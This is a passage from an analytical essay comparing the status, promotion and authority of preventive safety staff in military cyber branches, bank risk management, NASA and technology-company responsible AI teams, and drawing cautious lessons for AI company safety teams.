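Prestige was only part of the problem. A small team can respond to an incident, but patching requires thousands of administrators in different units to change how they run their machines. The services did not want an outside agency telling them how to do that. A program set up in 1998 to coordinate network security across the Defense Department was approved for at least 30 staff, but by 2001 had never filled more than 16 posts at once. Local administrators had little reason to push for security repairs themselves, because their job was to keep networks available and repairs can interrupt service.

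Maintainers therefore lacked formal authority as well as status. Raising their rank might have helped them recruit, but it would not have let them order another unit to take a vulnerable server offline.

The weakness remained after cyber operations had risen in status. In 2015 the Pentagon's leaders traced roughly 80% of incidents to users' poor habits, poor management of networks and data, and badly built networks. They assigned 11 tasks to address these problems, most of them due in 2016. Cyber Command became one of the military's ten top-level combatant commands in May 2018. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that seven of the 11 tasks were still incomplete. The auditors could not learn the status of seven of the 17 tasks in a second plan from 2015, because nobody was responsible for finishing them.

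### The Army's new branch

Cyber Command started work in 2010 as part of another command. Its first head, General Keith Alexander, asked the Army to send its cyber forces, but the Army had none that it could identify as such. In 2014 the Army created a cyber branch. A branch is one of the Army's basic professions, such as infantry or artillery, with its own school, insignia and career path. Lonergan and Snyder (2025), in *Cultural Change in Military Organizations*, ask why the Army created a new branch when it usually fits new technology into existing ones. It did not create an aviation branch, for example, until almost four decades after the Air Force became independent.

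The Army had two easier options. It could have left cyber work to the signal corps, which runs communications, and to military intelligence, where most of its cyber talent already served. Or it could have created a functional area, a specialty that officers join in mid-career after starting in another branch, as it had done for space. Its earlier experience with functional areas was discouraging. In the late 1990s the Army had opened a separate promotion track for officers in information operations, including specialists in computer networks, but the track did not bring them much respect. Senior officers continued to say that people chose such specialties because they could not succeed in a fighting branch, and the Army abolished the track in 2006.

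Lonergan and Snyder give most of the credit for the branch to a small group of officers they call "culture entrepreneurs". These officers worked at the edges of signals, intelligence and related fields, and many taught or did research at West Point, the Army's academy. They had argued for a branch in writing since about 2009. Arnold, Harrison and Conti (2014) made the case in *Towards A Career Path in Cyberspace Operations for Army Officers*, three days before the Army issued its order. They argued that an infantry officer builds expertise with each new assignment, while the Army typically forced an officer with cyber skills out of the field after a single tour.

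The advocates disagreed about when officers should enter cyber. Arnold and colleagues wanted most to join after three to seven years elsewhere, so that cyber units would understand the rest of the Army. Andrew Hall, who later directed the Army Cyber Institute, felt strongly that careers had to begin in the branch, and the Army did start to take in new lieutenants. Arnold and colleagues also noted that officers in several functional areas could already reach colonel while staying technical. The option the Army rejected might therefore have suited some experts better, although it would have given them less prestige.

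The group also had powerful backers, including Alexander, the Army's chief of staff Raymond Odierno, and the first two heads of Army Cyber Command, Rhett Hernandez and Edward Cardon. Cardon had previously commanded an infantry division. Lonergan and Snyder describe the change as coming from below, but their evidence also fits Rosen's theory. The study draws heavily on interviews with the branch's founders and articles they wrote, which may exaggerate the founders' role. The founders seem to have designed much of the branch, and the generals' support made it possible.

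Outside pressure explains less here than it did for naval aviation. The United States had not lost a cyber war, and civilian leaders mostly let each service organize its own staff. Rivalry between services had some effect, because Army leaders felt they had fallen behind the Air Force. But Lonergan and Snyder point out that rivalry cannot explain why the Army chose to create a branch, which no other service had done.

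The founders of the Army's cyber branch won acceptance by presenting cyber work as ordinary fighting in a new place. They wrote about maneuver and firepower in cyberspace. They named the branch "cyber" instead of "cyber corps" because several support branches have "corps" in their names. Its badge has crossed lightning bolts that resemble the infantry's crossed rifles, and its number, 17, falls between those of aviation and the special forces. The Army officially classed the branch with the combat branches.

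The founders had much less success in changing how the Army develops and promotes people. They wanted skilled programmers to be able to spend their whole careers in technical jobs, and some jobs to go to the best-qualified person of any rank. The Army kept its usual system, in which a central board, often without cyber specialists, favors officers who have led units. As a result, technically gifted officers who rise end up on the command track. Lonergan and Snyder conclude that the new culture fits badly into the Army's, and they report that the founders' influence waned over time. One founder, Gregory Conti, told them that "cyber is always an afterthought." *Assessing the Army's Cyber Force Structure* (Fernandes, Starck and colleagues, 2022) found that the Army's cyber forces had become more skilled but that its past decisions about structure still held them back.

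The branch's success also disadvantaged maintainers. Colonel John Conway, who built its school, had recommended that the branch "divorce itself" from intelligence and signals. The new branch took on attack and active defense, while the Army's specialists in protecting networks from known weaknesses stayed in the signal corps as support staff. The new branch's status rose partly because it was separate from these specialists.

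### The Air Force and the Navy

The Air Force put attackers and maintainers in a single career field. In April 2010 it turned all its communications officers, more than 3,000 people, into cyberspace officers. Lonergan and Snyder quote the scholar Sarah White, who called the change a "semantic rebranding". It happened this way largely because the commands that controlled electronic warfare and intelligence specialists refused to give them up, while communications officers were eager for higher status.

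The new name did not make the jobs equal. In 2013 Robert Lee, an Air Force lieutenant who led a cyber team, wrote that installing a vendor's patches "is not defense; it is maintenance." Lee thought maintenance might well be the more important work, but he wanted separate training for it. In a later survey, one cyberspace officer complained that the Air Force had turned "support" and "maintenance" into dirty words by calling everything "operations." The officer said combat units could see what most cyberspace officers actually did, so the new label made those officers less credible.

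The Navy resisted a separate career field for cyber officers the longest. In 2008 an elite study group recommended a community of cyber officers equal to those who fight on ships, in submarines and in aircraft. Two successive heads of the Navy disagreed, because they saw cyber operations as one part of a wider problem of managing intelligence and information. The Navy's codebreakers, who regarded cyber work as theirs, sided with the two heads. In 2010 the Navy created a specialty for cyber engineers, but its members had to move to another field after six years, so they could not rise above lieutenant. The Navy created a dedicated career field for cyber officers only in 2023, after Congress intervened. Outsiders had also forced the Navy to change its career paths in 1926, over carrier commands.

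Maintainers did worst in the Navy too. Its information professionals, who run the networks, lost command posts after 2000 as technology changed and the Navy gave work to civilian contractors. The officers who conduct attacks and active defense do not seem to have lost posts in the same way.

### Promotion, pay and command

By the summer of 2023, more than 45 American generals and admirals were involved in cyber work, and fewer than five had any technical experience in it. These figures come from *United States Cyber Force* (2024), a study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. The Army's cyber branch was only nine years old, so officers who had started there as lieutenants had not had time to become generals. But when the Navy faced the same shortage in aviation in the 1920s, it trained older officers in the field, whereas officers could still take command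 of cyber units with no hands-on experience.

Promotion rules made it hard for technical officers to catch up. Lospinoso (2018), in *Fish Out of Water*, explains that a cyber officer typically has one boss who directs missions and another who handles administration and writes the officer's evaluations. An officer who wants to be promoted therefore has to spend a year or two in an administrative command, away from technical work. Only about 3% of officers are promoted ahead of schedule. Szewczyk (2024), in *A Cyber Force Is Not the Only Solution*, adds that the Army's official career guides have never listed a technical cyber role and that technical depth has a negligible effect on promotion.

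Much of this is testimony from people who want change. Lospinoso and Szewczyk write from their own experience. The 3% figure covers officers of every kind, so it doesn't show that cyber officers do worse than others. FDD bases its case for a separate cyber service on more than 75 interviews with unnamed officers. Erica Lonergan wrote that study with Mark Montgomery, so it is not independent support for her article with Snyder.

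The audit in GAO's *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022) gives firmer figures. They show how many of its authorized posts the Army had filled in fiscal year 2021:

| Army specialists | Main work | Posts filled |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber officers and enlisted operators | Attack and active defense | 94–98% |
| Cyber warfare warrant officers | Attack and active defense | 68% |
| Enlisted network defenders | Finding weaknesses, support and some incident response | about 96% |
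| Information protection warrant officers | Securing and maintaining networks | 54% |

Warrant officers are technical experts who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers. The Army was short of both attackers and maintainers among its warrant officers, partly because the pandemic had disrupted their training. The shortage of maintainers was worse, but enlisted defenders were about as easy to find as enlisted attackers, so staffing alone does not show that maintenance was unattractive.

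The gap is clearer in pay. From 2020, soldiers certified for critical jobs, such as operating inside target networks, could get an extra $1,000 to $1,500 a month. That year, according to GAO, ten network defenders received a total of $2,950 in incentive pay. The Army tied this pay to certified roles in cyber units, which may explain why so few defenders got it.

Overall numbers can also hide shortages. The Army had filled 98% of its posts for enlisted cyber operators, but Cyber Command officials told GAO that three of the operators' eight roles, all of high value, were critically understaffed. Official certifications may be even less reliable. In 2018 Cyber Command announced that all 133 of its mission teams were fully capable. Several officers told FDD that the services had achieved this by moving the same skilled people from one team to the next as each came up for certification.

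Military cyber experts have unusually good job options outside the services. Szewczyk watched a junior soldier who earned less than $50,000 leave for a job that paid more than $150,000 to work with the same software. The services have responded mostly with money, spending at least $160 million a year on cyber retention bonuses from 2017 to 2021. Bonuses can save the Army money, because replacing an enlisted operator qualified to work inside target networks costs about $400,000, compared with a bonus of $92,000 spread over six years. But GAO found that all the services still had trouble keeping qualified people. The threat that cyber experts would leave had raised their pay but had not much changed who got promoted or who commanded.

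The debate has since moved to whether cyber specialists should have their own service. The fiscal year 2025 defense act ordered the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study the idea. By September 2025, FDD's *Building the Future U.S. Cyber Force* described a new service as "more a matter of 'when' than 'if'", but FDD had been campaigning for one. Lonergan and Snyder think a separate service might end the clash of cultures but could also reproduce the old problems in a new organization.

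A new cyber service would probably do little for maintainers. FDD's 2024 plan would start it with about 10,000 people. Cyber Command's mission teams have about 6,200, which FDD says is less than 3% of the military's cyber operations forces, implying a total of more than 200,000. Most of the rest run and protect networks, and nearly all of them would stay where they are.

### Prevention in an AI company

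Safety work at an AI company includes similar jobs. Some people attack the company's models to find dangerous behavior, known as red-teaming. Others do less visible work, such as limiting who can reach a model, checking that monitoring still works and repeating tests after each update. A company could give safety staff a real promotion path but promote the people who found spectacular failures, while those who prevent ordinary ones stayed junior. Someone judging a safety team's status should therefore ask which of its members have been promoted.

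Eligible Receiver suggests that even when a vivid demonstration convinces executives that a danger is real, they may choose a remedy that resembles work they already admire. In the armed forces that work was fighting, but in an AI lab it would more likely be research on powerful models. Safety researchers who publish striking experiments might therefore rise faster than those who keep safeguards switched on.

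The rise of cyber officers is weak evidence of whether a safety team could win an argument over a launch. Cyber attackers offered commanders an additional weapon, and the Army could create their branch without giving up any existing missions. Safety staff are much harder for an organization to accept because they often ask it to give something up, such as a release date or a share of its computing power.

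AI companies also have no warrior tradition that lowers the status of maintenance work, and they can highly value an engineer who keeps a large training run going.

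## Bank risk officers and NASA safety engineers: rank, pay and independence measured against results

Bank risk managers, like AI safety teams, often ask their organization to give something up, as when they tell traders to sell a profitable asset. They are also easier to study statistically than soldiers. In 1994 only 40% of large American banks had a chief risk officer, an executive who oversees risk across the whole bank. By 2008 all of them did, and all were going through the same financial crisis, so researchers can compare dozens of cases at once.

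### A score for the risk officer's standing

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether banks took less risk when their risk officers were important and their boards paid attention. They started with the 100 largest US bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks) and kept the 72 with publicly traded shares. These 72 held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From annual reports and regulatory filings, Ellul and Yerramilli collected six facts about each bank for every available year from 1994 to 2009:

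- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- the risk officer's pay, without shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's

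They combined the six facts into a single score with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures how the facts vary together. They didn't have to choose the weights themselves, but the weights don't reflect which facts restrain traders. The average score just before the crisis was about 0.67. Wells Fargo scored 1.27 and JPMorgan Chase 1.18, while Citigroup, the largest bank in the sample, scored 0.48.

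Relative pay is the part of the score closest to measuring internal status, but the data on it are poor. Companies had to disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives, and the risk officer was one of them in about a fifth of the observations. For other risk officers, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed a figure just below the fifth-highest salary. Where a bank had no risk officer, they used the chief financial officer's pay if they could. Most of the pay figures are therefore based on someone else's pay. They argue that these substitutes overstate the standing of weak risk officers and so make a real effect harder to find. Their results did grow stronger when they set pay to zero for banks without a risk officer.

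The score also doesn't measure career paths. A bank could raise its score by hiring a well-paid outsider, so the study tests the standing of one officer rather than Rosen's promotion path.

### Results in the crisis and in ordinary years

The study's main outcome is tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. A score one standard deviation higher went with 11% lower tail risk and an 89% higher return on assets. The 89% figure is so large partly because average profits were low in those years, and Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on either figure.

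They also followed the banks from 1995 to 2010, using equations of this form:

tail risk this year = a + b × (score last year) + controls + year effect + bank effect

The bank effect is a separate constant for each bank. It absorbs everything about a bank that stays the same, such as a lasting culture of caution, so b compares each bank with itself in other years. A rise of one standard deviation in the score went with a 13% fall in tail risk, which for an average bank means losing about 4.1% on its worst days instead of 4.7%. Without the bank effect, the fall was only 5%.

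These results are less solid than the study's summary suggests. Ellul and Yerramilli recalculated the weights every year, so a bank's score could change even if nothing inside the bank did. Their *Internet Appendix for "Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk"* (2012) repeats the analysis with fixed weights, and the link with tail risk is no longer statistically significant when each bank is compared with itself over time. The link also loses significance in this comparison when the score includes whether the managers' risk committee reports to the board. In the same comparison, the original score was still significantly linked to two other measures of risk, both based on how much a bank's share price varies.

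Some findings also changed between versions of the study. In the 2010 draft of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, banks with high scores traded fewer derivatives during the crisis but had no clear advantage in profits or share returns. In the final version, they had higher profits and returns but traded about as many derivatives as other banks. The final version accounts for differences between the very largest banks and other large ones, which probably explains the change in the derivatives result. In both versions, banks with high scores had fewer bad loans.

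The most useful test of status is the one in which Ellul and Yerramilli split the score into the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight. During the crisis, higher profits were associated mainly with higher relative pay for the risk officer, while fewer bad loans, lower tail risk and better share returns were associated mainly with better board oversight. Over the longer period, higher relative pay predicted lower tail risk when they compared different banks, but neither part of the score did when they compared each bank with itself over time. The risk officer's own standing may therefore matter, but much of the benefit in the crisis seems to have come from directors who understood finance and met often.

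*Risk governance*, a later study of US banks after regulators raised their standards, found that banks performed significantly better when their boards adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk to accept.

### Cautious banks may promote risk officers

In all such comparisons, a bank's attitude to risk may determine how it treats its risk officer, rather than the other way around. A bank whose leaders dislike risk may both take few risks and treat its risk officer well. In that case, raising the risk officer's pay at a reckless bank would not make it more cautious. A bank that plans to take large risks may also hire a powerful risk officer to manage them, which would hide any real benefit of the officer's power.

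Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of both patterns using Russia's 1998 financial crisis, which caused heavy losses at some American banks. Over the next decade, the worst-hit banks had lower risk-control scores than their peers and did not improve faster, though they should have if banks chose their controls to suit their risks. This suggests that each bank had a fairly fixed attitude to risk, which makes the first kind of reverse causation a serious worry.

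The bank effect in the equation controls for a bank's attitude to risk only if that attitude never changes. It would not account for a new chief executive who sells risky assets and promotes the risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore needed something that would change a bank's score without affecting its risk in any other way. Scores had risen across the industry between 1998 and 2000, so they used the average rise among other banks of similar size to predict each bank's score in later years. Banks with higher predicted scores had lower tail risk after 2001 and did better in the crisis.

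This method relies on the strong assumption that the changes at similar-sized banks had no other connection with a bank's later risk. Ellul and Yerramilli divided at most 72 banks into ten size groups, so the prediction is close to another measure of size, and the largest banks took more tail risk anyway. The equations control for size, but may do so imperfectly with so few banks. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changing attitudes to risk cannot explain the whole result. In *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), a review, Ellul adds that it is unclear what makes a risk function strong. The limited evidence points to the bank's overall governance, so a powerful risk officer may partly reflect a good board.

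A law that forces banks to appoint risk officers allows a cleaner test, because cautious banks are then not the only ones that have them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required large American banks to have a risk committee and a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a 2019 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, uses the Act as a natural experiment. But a bank can appoint a risk officer without respecting them, and the paper itself raises the possibility that banks would comply while treating the requirements as "nothing more than a nuisance". The experiment therefore tests the effect of having a risk officer and a committee more than the effect of rank or pay.

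### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

A risk officer can have high rank and still answer to the person whose plans they are supposed to question. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, tried to separate rank from the reporting line. They recorded how American banks organized risk management in 2006 and measured the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008.

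Rank alone made no clear difference. Aebi and colleagues found that, among 372 banks, those with a risk officer on the executive board, the bank's top management team, did no better than the rest after accounting for size, capital and other characteristics. Their estimates for 85 larger banks, for which they had more detail, imply that banks with a risk committee did better than those without one only if the committee met at least seven times a year, while the average committee met about four times.

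Banks whose risk officer reported to the board had returns about 24 percentage points higher over the 18 months than otherwise similar banks, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower. Profits showed the same pattern. Aebi and colleagues attribute this to a conflict of interest. A chief executive who wants growth may not pass a risk officer's objections on to the board, but an officer who reports to the board can raise them directly.

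However, these estimates rest on very few banks. Of the 85, seven had a risk officer who reported to the board and six had one who reported to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could have produced much of the result. Aebi and colleagues say that at most banks before the crisis, the head of risk reported to the chief financial officer and had no influence on strategy.

The risk officers at all six banks sat on the executive board, which is about as much formal rank as a risk officer could get, yet these banks did worst. If the result is right, rank does not make up for a poor reporting line. That would be a problem for the simplest version of the status argument. It would also be relevant to AI companies such as OpenAI, which placed its safety teams under its head of research in 2026.

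Aebi and colleagues could do less than Ellul and Yerramilli to establish causation. They measured each bank's organization before the crisis, so crisis losses cannot have caused the reporting line. But a careful board might both insist on hearing from the risk officer and steer the bank away from bad mortgages. They concede that they had no valid statistical way to rule this out. They controlled for how badly each bank had suffered in 1998, which should capture some of its lasting attitude to risk, and the result held among the 75 banks that had existed then.

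Aebi and colleagues also suggest why a bank might not want an effective risk officer. They argue that in good years a strict one could leave shareholders with lower returns than those at rival banks, and the share price might fall. But in their own data, banks with a risk officer on the executive board had about the same share returns before the crisis as other banks. Ellul and Yerramilli found that investors rewarded high-scoring banks during the crisis but not in ordinary years. An AI company that delays a model while its competitors release theirs might have a similar worry about returns.

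### Risk officers who favored more risk

The studies so far link a stronger risk function to less risk, but *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) describes the opposite. Around 2000, regulators introduced policies to control risk-taking, and many banks responded by appointing chief risk officers. These banks' holdings of new and complex derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower will default, then rose sharply. According to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), among the 157 largest US banks, those with a risk officer were far more likely to hold too many of the riskiest new kinds of derivatives.

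Pernell and colleagues propose two mechanisms. One is that risk officers needed to show their worth in companies that cared about shareholder returns, so they presented themselves as people who could increase profits, not just limit losses. Their stated aim became to maximize risk-adjusted returns, meaning profit for a given amount of risk. A bank that stays well below its risk limit looks wasteful by this standard. Pernell says in an American Sociological Association release that risk officers came to see the safety margin as something that "didn't serve shareholders", and derivatives as a way to take risk right up to the limit.

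The other mechanism is moral licensing, psychologists' term for people's tendency to behave worse after doing something that makes them feel responsible. Pernell and colleagues apply the idea to whole organizations. Once a bank had appointed a senior risk officer, other managers could assume that someone was dealing with risk. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, they then had less reason to police their own departments.

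Reverse causation could also produce this result. A bank that plans to expand in derivatives has a good reason to hire a risk officer first, and regulators may expect it to. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives businesses tended to have stronger risk functions, which fits that explanation. The appointments came before the growth in derivatives, but banks may already have been planning that growth. *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (2016), an earlier paper by Dobbin, describes chief executives and fund managers, as well as risk officers, as pushing banks to use more derivatives.

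The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Pernell and colleagues studied what happened when banks created the post of risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli mostly compared banks by how much standing they gave it. Appointing a risk officer could lead a bank to buy more derivatives, and banks with a strong risk function could still be safer than other banks that had a risk officer. The final version of Ellul and Yerramilli's study found no clear link between the score and derivatives trading during the crisis.

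If Pernell and colleagues are right, some risk officers did influence banks' decisions, but they encouraged risk. Specialists who want a seat among executives have reason to adopt the executives' aims, though the promotion argument tends to assume they keep their original aims as they rise. Moffett presented naval aviation as a help to battleships, and the Army's cyber officers described their work as ordinary fighting, but neither had to abandon their purpose. A safety team that gains standing by helping models ship faster might have to give up more of its purpose.

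Moral licensing could also affect an AI company whose safety team has high status. An engineer who notices odd behavior in a model may say nothing because testing for it is the safety team's job. Placing safety staff inside product teams might reduce this problem, although none of these studies tested that.

### NASA's dependent safety staff

The three bank studies measured risk officers' pay, rank, reporting lines and whether the post existed, but not whether the officers could block a trade. In their 2010 draft, Ellul and Yerramilli mention David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, who tried to warn senior managers about risky home loans but could not restrain them. This is only one case, but it shows the difference between giving advice and having the authority to stop a decision. The evidence from NASA on this difference is more detailed.

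In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch. A presidential commission blamed, among other things, a "silent safety" system that budget cuts had left without enough money, staff, independence or authority. On February 1, 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. While Columbia was still in orbit, engineers asked for images of the damaged area, but managers did not obtain them.

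The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organization, very different from the one NASA had in 1986. In its first briefings, NASA said that any employee could halt an operation over a suspected problem, which is about as much stop authority as an organization can give. The board concluded that this did not match reality. Managers had been overconfident, and people followed layers of regulations instead of the fundamentals of safety. An informal chain of command had also developed outside NASA's official rules, and the right to stop work had little value when it was unclear who was really making the decision.

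Money was a large part of the problem. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s. The safety staff depended on the shuttle program for their resources, so the managers whose work they checked also controlled what they could afford to investigate. Naval aviators had escaped a similar dependence when Congress gave them their own bureau and budget. Paying a safety chief as well as a bank risk officer would not solve this, because the chief could still lack the money for an independent test.

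Outside pressure can also fade. The Challenger disaster and the presidential commission that followed forced NASA to strengthen its safety organization, but 17 years later the Columbia accident board found many of the same weaknesses.

### The independent technical authority

The board recommended an independent technical engineering authority for the shuttle. It would control the technical requirements and all waivers, which allow a shuttle to fly without meeting a requirement. It would also verify that each shuttle was ready to launch and, as Spaceflight Now reported, "decide what is and is not an anomalous event." That last power mattered because the program had come to treat foam strikes as routine. The authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board.

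In a summary carried by Spaceflight Now, the board also called for NASA's headquarters safety office to have its own funding and direct "line authority" over all of the shuttle's safety staff, meaning the power to give them orders instead of advice. NASA had to prepare a detailed plan for these changes before the shuttle flew again and report to Congress on them every year. The annual reports were presumably meant to stop the reforms from fading as earlier ones had after 1986.

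Very little of this concerned careers. The board did say that NASA's culture depended on top managers' commitment to supporting junior staff who pointed out problems, but its main remedies were separate funding, a separate reporting line and the right to refuse a waiver. In an AI company, a similar body would decide whether a model could be released without meeting the company's safety framework, and the product team could not overrule it.

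An accident investigation is weaker evidence than a comparison of many organizations. The board studied a program that had failed, and other programs whose safety staff lacked independence may have avoided accidents. The board also did not show that an independent authority would have saved Columbia. Independence can leave inspectors too far from the work to spot problems, which is presumably one reason the board wanted the authority to consist of engineers who set the requirements themselves.

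NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, promised on the day the report came out that the agency would fully comply, according to PBS (2003). NASA set up an independent technical authority and reorganized the system within a few years. The agency retired the shuttle in 2011, but it still gives technical authority over engineering, safety and health to people outside the chain of program managers.

It is much harder to tell whether this made the shuttle safer. NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions after Columbia and lost no more crews. But it had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate it had about a 68% chance, or (111/113)^22, of flying 22 missions without a loss even if it had changed nothing. An AI company that has released 20 models without a disaster has similarly weak evidence that its safety team is the reason.

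## Ethics and safety teams at Google, Microsoft and Meta: what staff said about promotion and launches

NASA's technical authority can block a mission, but few ethics staff at technology companies have had a comparable right. From about 2018, Google, Microsoft, Facebook (now Meta) and similar companies hired people to make their AI products fairer, more private and less harmful, which the industry calls responsible AI. These staff usually dealt with biased algorithms rather than the dangerous capabilities that worry frontier labs. But like safety teams at those labs, they had to ask colleagues to delay or change products, and researchers have interviewed many of them.

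### The interview studies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people in the industry, published up to August 2025. It found that awareness of responsible AI had grown and that the work had become more professional and routine, but that the people doing it often still lacked training and support from their organizations. Interviews were used in 106 of the studies, with 27 participants on average, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. These studies describe well how staff experience their jobs, but they can hardly show what would happen if a company promoted them. Five of the nine researchers who conducted the review worked at Microsoft, one of the companies in question.

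*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) drew on interviews with 26 practitioners at 19 organizations. Most organizations acted only when the press or regulators pushed them. Nobody was clearly accountable for responsible AI work. The incentives of individuals and teams often conflicted with the company's stated mission, so an employee could do what the company said it wanted and get little reward for it.

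Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at launches and careers in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at companies with 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. They also spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars.

The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who agreed to talk may not be typical, as is also the case with people who resign and then speak publicly. The interviewees appear under invented names. One of the four authors worked at Google.

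### Launches, metrics and reorganizations

According to Ali and colleagues, product managers held the power in these companies and controlled engineers' time and much of the money that ethics staff needed, for example to replace a biased dataset. Executives set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Product teams were mostly friendly to ethics staff but told them there was no time. "Morgan", a former engineer who had done ethics work, said that sometimes no vice president would defend a team "getting in the way of somebody's product launch".

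The timing of reviews made this worse. Product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when any serious objection meant a delay. Ethics staff had better experiences when they saw a product early, because its design was still easy to change.

Promotion criteria added to the pressure to launch. Companies judged teams on measures such as revenue or monthly users, and employees' careers depended on improving those numbers and meeting deadlines. An engineer who stopped to investigate a possible harm could fall behind on both.

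Ethics staff had no comparable number. "James" interned at a company that made money by keeping users engaged. His job was to find evidence that restraining a feature would cost less than leaving it alone, but he never saw any that was strong enough. Engineers who agreed to test a model for bias sometimes asked what score it had to reach, perhaps 80% or 85%, and ethics staff often had no good answer. When ethics staff prevented a problem, they also had little evidence of it to show, like the people who maintain military networks.

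Without rank or numbers, ethics and safety staff relied on personal ties. "Dave", who worked in a trust and safety team, would find out who had influence on a product team before presenting results to it. Others learned the team's jargon or cultivated allies in middle management. Frequent reorganizations broke these ties. James had three bosses during a three-month internship. Reorganizations also disrupt product teams, but a new product manager still controls a budget and a schedule, while an adviser who relies on acquaintances for influence has to build new relationships.

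Some ethics staff were little known to the people they were supposed to influence. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. This is a tiny sample of acquaintances, but the result fits what the ethics staff described.

As a result, objecting became a personal risk. Dave had started the ethics work at one company but left because he expected to become the person who had to tell teams to cancel a launch. He said people in that position were "often not senior enough to be making those decisions". Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalized groups, who were often the most committed to the work.

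### What the staff thought would help

These accounts support the claim that low status weakens a team, but the interviewees mostly wanted leaders to back them, require reviews early in a product's development and give them authority to insist on changes before launch, rather than promote them. A few worked at companies that already required an impact assessment for each product, then a committee's approval if the use was sensitive, and they usually liked this system. Interviewees also generally agreed that regulation, especially with fines, would make executives take the work more seriously.

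The staff cited rival explanations, namely leaders' commitment, the authority to stop launches and outside pressure, at least as much as their own rank. People who lack authority may overestimate how much it would help them. NASA's staff supposedly had the right to halt an operation, but it helped them very little.

Ali and colleagues didn't count how often ethics staff were promoted or compare companies that promoted them with companies that didn't. The evidence on promotion concerns product staff as much as ethics staff. If engineers can advance only by launching products, giving a few ethics specialists their own promotion path may not change much. It might be more useful to change what earns an engineer a promotion, as the Navy did when it gave ambitious battleship officers a reason to learn about aviation.

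Some staff got results without high rank. "Kate", a PhD student who had worked at several companies, rarely mentioned fairness or ethics and instead told teams, "I'm here to help you make a better product." William Moffett had persuaded battleship officers to support naval aviation in a similar way. This approach works when the harm is also a product defect, such as a speech system that fails for some accents. It is much less useful when the product should not exist. Several interviewees described cases where the right solution was not to use AI at all.

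### Google, Microsoft and Meta, 2020 to 2023

The best-known dispute began at Google in late 2020. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led its Ethical AI team, part of Jeff Dean's research division. They and several colleagues had written a paper on the risks of large language models, including energy use and biases absorbed from training text. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for doing so and said that if managers did not meet them, she would arrange a date to leave.

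Google ended Gebru's employment immediately, in early December. Dean said the paper ignored relevant research and did not meet the company's standards. He also said Google had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

The immediate dispute was about a publication, so it is weak evidence of whether the team could have stopped a product. Still, a strong outside reputation did not protect Gebru, a team leader, from her own managers. Her departure may also have discouraged others, since many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed cited it as evidence of the risks they faced.

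Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. It had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganization in October 2022 left about seven. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that top executives wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had eliminated the rest of the team during a round of 10,000 job cuts.

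The team had objected to Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Its members warned that the tool could imitate living artists and reduce their income, and proposed blocking requests that named those artists. Former employees said Microsoft began public testing without adopting the team's proposals. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch in response to the team's concerns. If so, the team influenced a release even while losing most of its staff, but the two accounts are hard to reconcile. The company kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets its rules, and said it had increased the number of people doing such work over the previous six years.

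Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the first head of what became Meta's Responsible AI team, had earlier helped spread machine learning through Facebook's products. He had the kind of credentials Rosen thought a sponsor needed. But a respected leader does not necessarily get to choose which problems a team works on. In 2021, the journalist Karen Hao argued in MIT Technology Review that the team concentrated on bias because tackling misinformation could have reduced the company's growth.

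Meta broke up the team in November 2023, moving most members to the group that built generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. There was no publicly known dispute over a particular launch. Meta said that it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI and that the staff would still support this work across the company.

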